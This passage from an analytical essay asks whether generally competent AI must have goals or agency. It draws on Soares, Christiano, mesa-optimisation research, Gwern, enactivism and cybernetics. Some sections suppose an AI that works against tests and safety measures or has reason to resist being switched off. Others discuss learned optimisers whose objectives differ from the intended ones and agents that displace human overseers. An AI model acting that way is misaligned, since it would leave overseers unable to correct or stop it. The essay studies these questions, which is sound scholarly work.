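Not all wants resist being changed, either. One commenter compared many human desires to a business that opens when apple pies are profitable and closes when they are not, without ever aiming at its own survival. Another commenter replied that such desires are merely instrumental, and that the final goals behind them, such as money or status, do persist. The first commenter answered with the example of a Go player, who seems to value elegant moves for their own sake but whose sense of elegance changes as the player learns what works. If machines' goals are more like this, machines may work effectively towards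 one outcome for months and then give it up easily.

### Christiano's objection

Much of the discussion under Soares's post was about a machine that only answers questions. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, imagined a system good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome X. He thought it unclear whether such a system wants X in any sense that matters to AI risk. To find out, we can ask it about a different outcome, Y. If it is just as helpful about Y, it is skilled at working out what leads to what, and the person asking supplies the goal.

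In the footbridge example, the town's engineer asks an adviser program every morning what to do next to get the bridge built, and it recommends another steel supplier or a new design for the railings. In the afternoon, a resident who hates the bridge asks the same program how to stop it, and it recommends an appeal to the planning inspector. The program gives both of them good advice and works toward neither outcome when nobody is asking, yet its advice could get the bridge finished on time.

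A commenter in the thread quoted Soares's answer to a similar proposal from an earlier discussion. He thought an adviser could not hand over a complete plan, because the world is too large and chaotic. Even if each week of a one-year project could turn out in only three ways, the year could go in 3⁵², or over six million billion billion, ways, and a plan covering them all would be impossibly long. A shorter plan would need instructions such as "run the experiment and think about the result", and whoever carried it out would have to be able to think. Soares called reasoners "a way of compressing plans". An adviser asked for the whole plan will therefore fail, offer a plan that includes running a reasoner, or ask for fresh observations and suggest one action at a time. He thought that calling the system an oracle in the last case gave people false comfort, because they would be following steps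 they could not understand.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, couldn't see why people shouldn't ask again each time something happens. The engineer does this, and she doesn't need a plan for the whole year. Soares's point about the size of plans shows that somebody or something must keep thinking as the work goes on, but not that the adviser must want the bridge. His worry about steps nobody can understand is a good reason to be cautious with advisers, but it would apply equally to an adviser that wants nothing.

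Another commenter suggested looking at where people draw the boundary of the system. A calculator is a tool, even inside a larger machine that pursues a goal. Similarly, the engineer and her adviser together steer towards the bridge, but the adviser alone does not. Suppose the town replaces the engineer with a short program, which programmers call a scaffold, that puts the same question to the adviser every morning and carries out the answer. The combination will find new steel and rebuild the scaffolding on the river without anyone directing it, so it wants the bridge in Soares's sense. But someone could edit one line of the program, and from the next morning the combination would work just as hard to stop the bridge.

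Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that wants set by a prompt are still wants. Soares had claimed only that success at long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting must be hidden or beyond anyone's control. Kokotajlo thought that language models already wanted things to some degree when developers gave them suitable prompts and scaffolds, and that later systems would do so more. He agreed that a machine whose wants people could read and change would be very safe. He doubted that wants would stay readable and changeable if developers trained systems heavily by trial and error, but he treated that as a separate question.

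Christiano objected that the argument used "want" in two senses. In the first, any system that people use to complete a long task wants to complete it, more or less by definition. In the second, a system that wants something will work against tests and safety measures that get in its way. He thought the argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between the two. If a new prompt can change what a system wants, its makers can also test and correct it, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on the assumption that they can't.

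Kokotajlo is right about the definition. The scaffolded adviser brings about the bridge despite many obstacles, so it meets Soares's definition regardless of who chose the outcome or how easily it can change. But Christiano is right that we can conclude little about danger from this. The arithmetic of persistence shows that the whole system must keep steering toward the outcome while it works on the task. It gives no reason to think that the system must keep the same outcome from one task to the next, or defend that outcome against the people who set it.

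The adviser's defenders also disagreed about whether giving good answers requires wanting something. One commenter said that people can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. A defender of Soares replied that these people still want something else, perhaps to win an argument, and that a machine that answers enough hard questions would probably have goals too. But a system can be good at explaining solutions without doing anything to make sure that its explanations get through. The adviser might take no precaution against being unplugged halfway through a sentence about steel, and it would then fail Soares's test even for the goal of answering questions.

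One commenter accepted that Soares's argument applies to plans that people have to carry out amid surprises, but was unsure about design work, which someone can do at a desk. Another replied that a program able to design a fusion power plant would have to foresee obstacles and revise its design to overcome them, so it might do much the same thinking as an agent, with a simulation in place of the world. That seems likely, because a program that alters a simulated bridge until the bridge stops falling down is steering towards an outcome, although the outcome exists only in the simulation. Whether it would steer real events in the same way depends on what it can act on and what its makers trained it to do. Soares's definition, which concerns behaviour, doesn't settle that question.

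### Short wants for long projects

Greenblatt proposed a way for a machine that looks only a short way ahead to complete long projects. Suppose a project takes six months, and a person reviews each hour of the machine's work and rates how much it seems to help the project. The machine learns to do work that earns good ratings. It may come to want the ratings, or something correlated with them, but it never has to want the result six months away, because the reviewer considers that result when rating the work. He compared the machine to an employee who thinks only about the current week's work, under a manager who cares about next year.

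A commenter answered that employees do want things, and that a company gets things done because each person wants to satisfy their boss. Greenblatt agreed, but questioned whether any of them has to want a distant outcome. This matters for Russell's argument about the off switch, because a machine that cares only about the next hour's rating has some reason to stay on for that hour, but much less reason to gather money or influence that would be useful months later.

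The drawback is that reviewers can reward only what they recognise as progress. If the machine tries an unusual approach to the foundations that looks like a waste of time for the first three weeks, it will get poor ratings and learn to abandon that approach. A machine rewarded for the finished bridge could learn to persist with it. Greenblatt acknowledged that his method might perform worse, but thought it unclear whether it would perform much worse. He also pointed out that rewarding results after six months is expensive, because each round of feedback takes six months.

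The dispute can be partly checked against what AI systems have since done. Christiano asked Soares to name a task that machines couldn't do until they started to want things, and another commenter put odds on a machine writing good novels while remaining a tool. Christiano expected more capable systems to want things more often, but he thought this would come from training them to earn high reward in many different situations, not specifically from the length of their tasks.

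### What competence at many goals proves

Soares and his critics argued with examples, whereas Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem. It addresses the related question of whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. If he was right, that would support enactivists, who deny that thinking is primarily computation on an inner model.

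The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions to choose from. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes, and a world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent is a rule for choosing an action, given a goal and the history so far. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals put simple ones in sequence or offer a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues' example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, by a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault.

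They measure competence with two numbers. The depth *n* is the greatest number of consecutive sub-goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ means that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. They don't assume that the agent obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and note that current agents don't obey them.

Suppose that *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem is that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

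|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action works half the time (*P* = 0.5) and an agent does only half as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5). If the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate will be within 10 percentage points of the truth. With 10,001 sub-goals, it will be within one point. So an agent that can pursue long enough sequences of goals must have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

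The proof relies on inferring a probability from an agent's choices, without the agent having to state it. Imagine a lever that sometimes opens a gate. Someone tells the agent to pull it 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two results: the gate opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent will commit to the more likely result. Suppose the agent then faces the same task with other numbers in place of 30. If it chooses "more than" for every number up to 69 and "at most" from 70 upwards, the lever probably works about 70 per cent of the time.

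By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals it must achieve with its very next action, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Roughly, it can choose well by knowing which action is more likely to work, without knowing how likely each one is to work. This fits Soares's view that long tasks demand something that short ones don't, but according to the theorem, they demand knowledge.

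Brooks's defenders can still say that the agent doesn't consult an inner model when it acts. The theorem shows that someone could extract the information from the agent's pattern of choices, but the agent may not store it as a model or use it to plan. The theorem's assumptions also leave out much of what makes the footbridge hard. The agent in the theorem sees everything, and the probabilities in its world stay fixed, whereas the town's machine can't see the supplier's accounts, and the council can change its rules.

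A world model is not a goal either. A map shows how to reach the river and how to avoid it, and a driver who knows the map perfectly may have no wish to go anywhere. Richens and colleagues define the two separately, since a person gives the agent its goal along with the history. They also compare their result with two older kinds of inference. A planner uses a goal and a world model to find a way of acting. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer the goal from a way of acting and a world model. The theorem shows how to recover the world model from the goal and the way of acting.

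The agent in the theorem is quite close to the system Christiano described. It steers towards the lever, the gate or the engineer, depending on what someone asks for, and it is competent in that it can do this for a very large set of goals. While it has a goal, it wants the outcome in Soares's sense. Its behaviour without a goal is undefined, because the rule that makes up the agent needs a goal before it can return any action.

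## Do training and competition select for systems with goals?

Even if a generally competent machine without goals is possible, nobody may ever build one, because training, markets or evolution may favour goal-directed systems. An argument that they will is called a selection argument. Training adjusts a program until it scores well, which may produce a program that searches for ways to reach an objective. Buyers may prefer products that act over products that only advise. And a system that acts while it is learning may learn more than one that only watches. These processes favour internal search, acting without approval and exploration, but none of those is quite the same as having a goal.

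### Search inside a trained network

A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the vast number of internal settings in a neural network, adjusting them in small steps that improve the network's score on some task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when this process would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may likewise do well without searching, because training has given them useful rules of thumb.

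Hubinger and colleagues called a trained network that does search a mesa-optimiser. Their definition depends on what happens inside a system, whereas Soares's definition of wanting depends on what a system brings about.

They used a simple model to show why training might favour search. Suppose a network will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can supply *P* bits of improvement in total, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of the total, and training spreads the rest over all *N* situations. The number of bits that each situation gets is then

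(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The *x* isn't divided by *N*, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 50 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits for each, and a network that uses half of *P* for search gets 60. With 500 kinds, the network without search gets 2 bits for each, and the one with search gets 11.

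For a system with general competence, *N* is very large, so the model favours search. But the model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, whereas real situations overlap. For example, reading the instructions first is a good habit with nearly every machine, and training has to instil it only once. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

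They also argued that training tends to favour simple solutions. A list of every turn in a long maze is complicated, while a procedure for solving mazes is fairly short, so training on a single maze might produce a program that can solve any maze.

In other conditions, they expected training not to produce search. A network can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following a few simple rules, so it doesn't need to plan. Searching takes time whenever the network runs, so developers who penalise slow answers will favour simple learned rules instead. Training also moves in small steps that mostly have to improve the score, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

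Researchers have since found planning in networks that nobody built to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They could predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push each box. The network internally formed routes from boxes to targets and replaced those that were blocked. When the researchers altered these routes, the network's behaviour changed to match. This is good evidence that training can produce planning, although Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective represented inside the network.

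A network can also plan ahead without acting on the plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that the network in the chess engine Leela looks ahead along a line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) added evidence that it considers several lines and can look up to seven moves ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) then examined thousands of puzzles that this network, playing without the engine's usual search program, solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. The look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favour safe moves over winning sacrifices. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Because safe moves are usually good, training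 had instilled a bias towards them as well as look-ahead, and the two sometimes conflict. Training can therefore produce search without producing a system whose behaviour consistently serves one objective.

Training also doesn't settle what the objective will be. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and it gets the same score either way. The difference shows only in a maze with a blue door and some other red object. Training selects for good performance on the training tasks, and different goals, or a mixture of habits, can produce the same performance.

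### Products that act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide what to do. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools. He pointed out that people who ask for directions want to be at their destination and would rather not drive.

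Human approval also takes time. Suppose a decision takes a program ten seconds and its human overseer another ten. Making the program a hundred times faster cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10.1, while removing the overseer as well cuts it to 0.1. The overseer may not improve the decisions either. When people first played chess with computer help, they chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake.

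The products of 2026 support his view, at least for work done on computers. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2025) count coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor Agent among the most commercially mature. They report that organisations already use such agents in software engineering, research and business, while robots and self-driving vehicles largely remain in research and early use. They also cite a survey in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents, though that figure includes developers who were only exploring them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because users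 want it.

Gwern accepted that laws, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change, but thought the pressure would remain. Governments sometimes intervene. Chai and Railton report that access to two of Anthropic's models stopped for a time after the White House stepped in.

Buyers, however, want machines that pursue the buyers' goals. A driverless taxi is goal-directed in Soares's sense because it has to steer round obstacles towards its destination, but the passenger chooses that destination. Few passengers would use a taxi that cared about going somewhere else. The market therefore favours goal-directed systems but, as far as buyers can tell the difference, selects against systems with a concern of their own.

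### Acting in order to learn

Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data learns faster. Suppose a glue melts at some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees. Someone who chooses the test temperatures can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so ten tests will narrow it to one degree. Someone who only sees the results of tests at random temperatures will need about two thousand to do as well. In harder cases, watching random trials may teach almost nothing. A record of a robot arm's random movements, for example, would probably not contain a single successful grip.

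AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows the difference. It learned to play at a professional level by predicting the moves in human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games.

Chai and Railton use such cases to argue more generally that intelligence and agency evolved together, because every action is also an experiment. An agent acts on an expectation and can learn something whenever the outcome differs from it. The larva of a sponge has only a precursor of a nervous system, yet it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. Even the earliest agents had to get what they needed to survive and reproduce, and acting gave them feedback on how well they were doing. Over time this produced agents that could solve a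 wider range of problems in a wider range of surroundings. On this view, intelligence could not have emerged without the agency needed to sustain it.

Like enactivists, Chai and Railton start from organisms that must act to stay alive. But they think acting matters for intelligence because of the information it provides, and a machine that cannot die could get that information too. They expect agency to become more and more central to AI research.

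The enactivist argument is persuasive about how intelligence began, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system must act for itself. A student can learn a glue's melting point from a table someone else compiled. Language models learned from an enormous record of what people found out by acting. The record has gaps, and a system facing something new may need fresh experiments, but it could ask a person to carry them out. A program can also act while it learns and then stop, as when someone uses a trained chess program only to recommend moves.

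Learning by acting also doesn't require a system to choose its own ends. Chai and Railton note that human operators mostly set the goals of today's AI agents, while the agents choose only sub-goals and plans. They think natural agents came to revise their ends as well because fixed responses make an agent less flexible when circumstances change. That is a reason to expect some similar pressure on machines, though an operator who can supply a new goal at any time provides much of the same flexibility.

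### Why a tendency is not an entailment

Selection makes some kinds of system more common than others, much as Grace thinks coherence does, but the entailment claim allows no exceptions. Competition among restaurants favours those that take cards, for example, but a cash-only place is still a restaurant. Evolution has produced both plants and people, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that plants aren't trying to achieve anything. Plants rely on responses that evolution tuned in advance. They aren't generally competent, so they don't refute the entailment claim, but they show how much the results of a single selection process can vary.

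Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But even if the best tool is worse than the best agent, it might still handle nearly any problem.

The market argument fits badly with the entailment claim. Buyers can choose agents over generally competent tools only if such tools are available, and the entailment claim implies that they never will be. The training argument fits better, because it may be that no network of practical size can do well at enough tasks without searching. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was arguably true of chess. Even so, a network might search for a checkmate in one task and a cheap flight in the next, without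 keeping any one objective across tasks.

People can also try to resist the pressure toward systems with goals. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that many narrow AI services could together provide the abilities of a general agent and would outcompete such agents economically. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals in it.

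### Wider knowledge, narrow desires

Bostrom suggested that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a system built for powerful search. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a specialised system cannot become a general agent in this way, however intelligent it becomes. They start from the common philosophical view that action requires both beliefs and desires, and that the two are distinct. To desire something, in their sense, is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Like wanting in Soares's sense, this requires no feeling.

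They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, that desire produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to get its pieces into a winning position is much less productive, because it can produce only further desires about the board. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

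Their argument runs as follows:

1. A general agent, one that can act in many different kinds of situation, needs productive desires.
2. A system can acquire new beliefs by observing the world, but it can acquire new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence.
3. Unproductive desires cannot give rise to more productive ones.
4. So a system with only unproductive desires cannot become a general agent by learning and improving itself.

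The second premise relies on a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can confirm or refute a wish for rain. If the argument is sound, a system's knowledge could grow without limit while its goals stayed as narrow as they were at the start. That would directly challenge the entailment claim, provided that knowledge without broad desires is enough for general competence.

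It can be hard to tell how productive a desire is, though. Jebari and Lundborg imagine a machine that wants to produce pig iron from iron ore. While it knows little, it looks like a specialised tool. Once it learns that there is ore under people's houses, the same desire gives it a reason to remove the houses. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, because real machines have far more specific desires than people attribute to them. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, follows instructions such as changing direction when it bumps into something, and isn't trying to clean the room. This is a fair description of a simple robot, but Jebari and Lundborg leave a full case against the pig-iron machine for another occasion.

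AlphaZero fits their argument well. It became far better than any human at chess without acquiring desires about anything else. But its knowledge was also limited to chess, so it can't show whether a system could become broadly competent while its desires stayed narrow.

A language model is a better test. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge range of texts, and it becomes able to discuss law, chemistry and footbridges. If it has any desire at this stage, the obvious candidate is the desire to predict the next word, which is about as narrow as AlphaZero's. So far this supports Jebari and Lundborg, because the model has gained broad knowledge without gaining a broader goal.

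Training a model to predict might also produce search, however. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that learned optimisation can arise in next-word prediction as well as in systems trained to act. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that because people plan, a network that predicts what people do may need machinery for planning, and could reuse it for other purposes. Gwern took the possibility more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. But a model that predicts people with opposite aims need not share their aims, any more than the footbridge adviser does.

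Developers then train the model to follow instructions. This gives it a disposition to do what the user asks, which is extremely productive in Jebari and Lundborg's sense. Combined with the belief that the user wants a footbridge, the disposition produces a desire for a footbridge, and it can likewise produce a desire for nearly anything else a user might want. By their definition, such a model is a general agent once it has the means to act.

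This doesn't refute their argument, because the new desire came from the developers and not from the model's own learning. They count natural selection as an outside influence that can produce productive desires, and training is another. So their argument gives no reason to think that training will leave a system's goals narrow. But it helps explain how a model could know a lot about footbridges and not want one until somebody asks for it.

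## Do the two sides mean the same thing by competence and agency?

A language model that can act on its users' goals counts as a general agent for Jebari and Lundborg, but Jaeger would say it isn't an agent at all. He wants people to say "algorithm" instead of "AI agent". He accepts that part of the problem is vocabulary, because disciplines use the same words very differently. He denies only that algorithms have agency in the biological sense. The two sides also define general intelligence differently, and some of their definitions already include an agent.

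### What counts as general intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence mentions an agent, but their mathematical version of 2007 shows how little they meant by the word. They score an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. If π's expected total reward is 0.8 in an environment that takes 3 bits to describe, that environment adds 0.8/2³, or 0.1, to π's score.

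In this formula, an agent is any rule for choosing the next action given what has happened so far. Even a rule that always picks the same action is an agent, though it has very little intelligence. The environment supplies the reward, so the goal comes from outside the agent. By this definition, every generally intelligent system is an agent, but so is a program that only answers questions, if someone scores the answers.

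In the passages Cannon quotes, Bostrom's definition is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. This skill can serve any goal, and the definition doesn't mention an agent. The footbridge adviser has plenty of this skill. A risk theorist who uses Bostrom's definition must therefore argue for the entailment claim, as Soares did.

Some recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) include autonomy. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, quote OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They prefer to define it as a system that has expert-level ability at a wide range of non-physical tasks and can work alone on tasks that take days, weeks or longer. They then ask whether any such system would have to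 be a subject, a being with its own intentions, norms and knowledge of its own mind. They find their definition too vague to answer this question, but think that working alone for so long may require agency, independent thought and some inner continuity.

However, working unsupervised is different from choosing one's own work. A builder may spend a month unsupervised in a client's kitchen, but the client decided that it should have a new floor. If the definition of competence requires long unsupervised work, the claim that competence entails agency is nearly true in Soares's sense of wanting, which is about behaviour, but remains open in Jaeger's sense.

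Jaeger thinks that researchers who equate intelligence with problem solving overlook the work of identifying the problem. Cannon makes the same point about the definitions used by Legg and Hutter and by Bostrom. Jaeger's list of abilities, which he takes from Herbert Roitblat, includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". He also describes natural agents as beings that can define and pursue their own goals, so the entailment claim is partly true by definition.

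A broadly competent system needs at least some of this item. When its steel supplier goes bankrupt, the footbridge machine has to set itself the goal of finding timber, which is a choice of means. It may also have to work out what people really want. Russell proposed a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what they are and learns about them from people's behaviour. This machine would often adjust its goals, and might drop a hotel search on learning that the guest was in hospital, but it would always be acting on someone else's preferences. A retired engineer who takes up the cello goes further, by choosing an end that nobody supplied.

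General competence plausibly requires choosing means and working out what people want. It is harder to name a problem that a machine could not solve without having taken up the cello. If Jaeger's item did not include the word "autonomously", Russell's machine could satisfy it, and Jaeger would have to rely on his other arguments.

He also says that common sense applies only within the life of a social organism, that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, and that an algorithm can't find a new way to frame a problem because its instructions and data give it only one. These claims suggest predictions about performance, which, unlike definitions, can turn out to be false. For example, a system that can't handle double meanings should misread jokes and headlines in ways that people notice.

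### The torpedo and the pilot

The dispute about agency predates the term "artificial intelligence". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to show that scientists could talk about purpose without supposing that future events cause present ones. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

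Rosenblueth and his co-authors looked at an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They held that only some machines are purposeful in this sense. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final position. Someone can aim a gun at a target, but the gun works equally well when fired at random. But they called a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

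The torpedo works by negative feedback, detecting how far its course is from the target and steering to reduce the error. If the ship turns, the error changes and the torpedo turns too. If it corrects too strongly, it overshoots, first to one side and then further to the other, until it misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth.

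Rosenblueth and colleagues also graded feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the stone and the target. The researchers suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. None of these grades depends on being alive, and the researchers had so far seen no difference in kind that would require separate methods for studying organisms and machines.

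Hans Jonas, whose account of metabolism and need later inspired enactivists, replied in 1952. The philosopher Carl Sachs reconstructs the exchange in *Naturalized Teleology* (2023). Jonas first imagined a human pilot steering the torpedo, in which case the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is an instrument. He then imagined replacing the pilot with a regulator connected to the sensors and the rudder. The regulator is one more mechanical part with no purpose of its own, and Jonas saw no reason why adding it should give the torpedo as a whole a purpose. He concluded that feedback may be necessary for an animal's kind of purpose but can't be sufficient, because an animal acts out of need, concern or interest.

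Replacing the pilot with parts that have no purposes does not by itself show that the whole torpedo has none. The enzymes in a bacterium have no purposes individually either, yet Jonas said that the whole bacterium does. On his view, the bacterium differs from the torpedo because it has to keep acting in order to exist. The argument therefore depends on his account of need, and the story about the pilot mainly illustrates it.

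The two sides also used "intrinsic" differently. The cyberneticists called the torpedo's purpose intrinsic because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo works. Jonas meant a purpose that a thing has for its own sake. Sailors on the target ship need only the first meaning to predict that the torpedo will follow if they turn. Jonas's meaning matters to someone who asks whether a miss would be bad for the torpedo.

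Jonas also thought science could never explain real purpose, and that we recognise it only because we are alive ourselves. Sachs accepts Jonas's criticism of cybernetics but rejects this claim. Feedback corrects a torpedo's course, whereas the circular processes in an organism sustain one another and the organism as a whole. Sachs thinks biologists can explain an organism's purpose by these processes, without appealing to anyone's experience of being alive. If Sachs is right, someone could accept the distinction between organisms and torpedoes without accepting Jonas's phenomenology.

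### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this distinction into a test in *Defining Agency* (2009). They began with definitions common in AI and robotics, such as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's, which counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as perceiving its surroundings with sensors and acting on them with effectors. They objected that such definitions rely on words like "perceiving" and "acting", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions.

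The first is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every system depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry, the second condition, means that the system must be a source of activity and not just undergo what happens to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had tried to capture this with energy, so they classed the soaring flight of a bird as passive, because the wind supplies the power. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to count gliding as something the bird does. They wrote the interaction roughly as follows:

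- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment change each other. In the third, which holds only for a limited time, the system changes some of the conditions. A diver who jumps off a cliff uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. Someone blown off the cliff by the wind falls in much the same way but didn't bring about the change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the state.

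The enactivists' last condition for agency is normativity. A system must regulate its activity by a standard of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet doesn't qualify because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person who has them, but they aren't actions because they aren't attempts at anything. When a mother cat warms her kitten, she meets a standard that comes from the kitten's body, but the action is hers.

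Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a self-sustaining organisation can satisfy all three conditions at once. Each process in it depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Such a network is an agent when it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network going. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) draws the contrast with ordinary physics by saying that in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

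On this account, being alive and having to regulate one's surroundings is enough for agency, but it isn't required. The processes could also be patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices. The account excludes any system that only satisfies standards imposed from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that a system optimising an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency, which rules out most of what AI researchers call agents.

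They call theirs a definition of minimal agency and don't claim that every other use of the word is wrong. Many philosophers use it in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intentions, and the standard theory says that an agent's mental states and events cause intentional action. The entry adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. A bacterium may be such a being, and neither a risk theorist nor an enactivist needs to say it has intentions.

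### Agency by degrees

Several writers take positions between the torpedo and the bacterium. In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reward can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. A thermostat always responds to cold in the same way, but a system trained by reward learns to act in ways that have been rewarded. Butlin adds that if such a system also uses a model of its environment to search ahead, we might reasonably say that it acts for reasons. An enactivist will object that a designer chose the reward.

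In "Understanding Artificial Agency", the philosopher Leonard Dung describes agency along several dimensions: how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. On this view, two systems can have different kinds of agency without either having more of it overall.

Chai and Railton take a similar approach, with seven capacities:

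- representing the environment, its own state and its options
- having or acquiring goals and using resources to pursue them
- expecting some options to turn out better than others
- choosing what to do
- planning and monitoring its own progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of the features on this list. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has them to a low but real degree, and so does a sponge larva. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner and the larva are agents, as long as people keep their limits in mind. They contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, which may trace a similar path but isn't using anything to accomplish a task.

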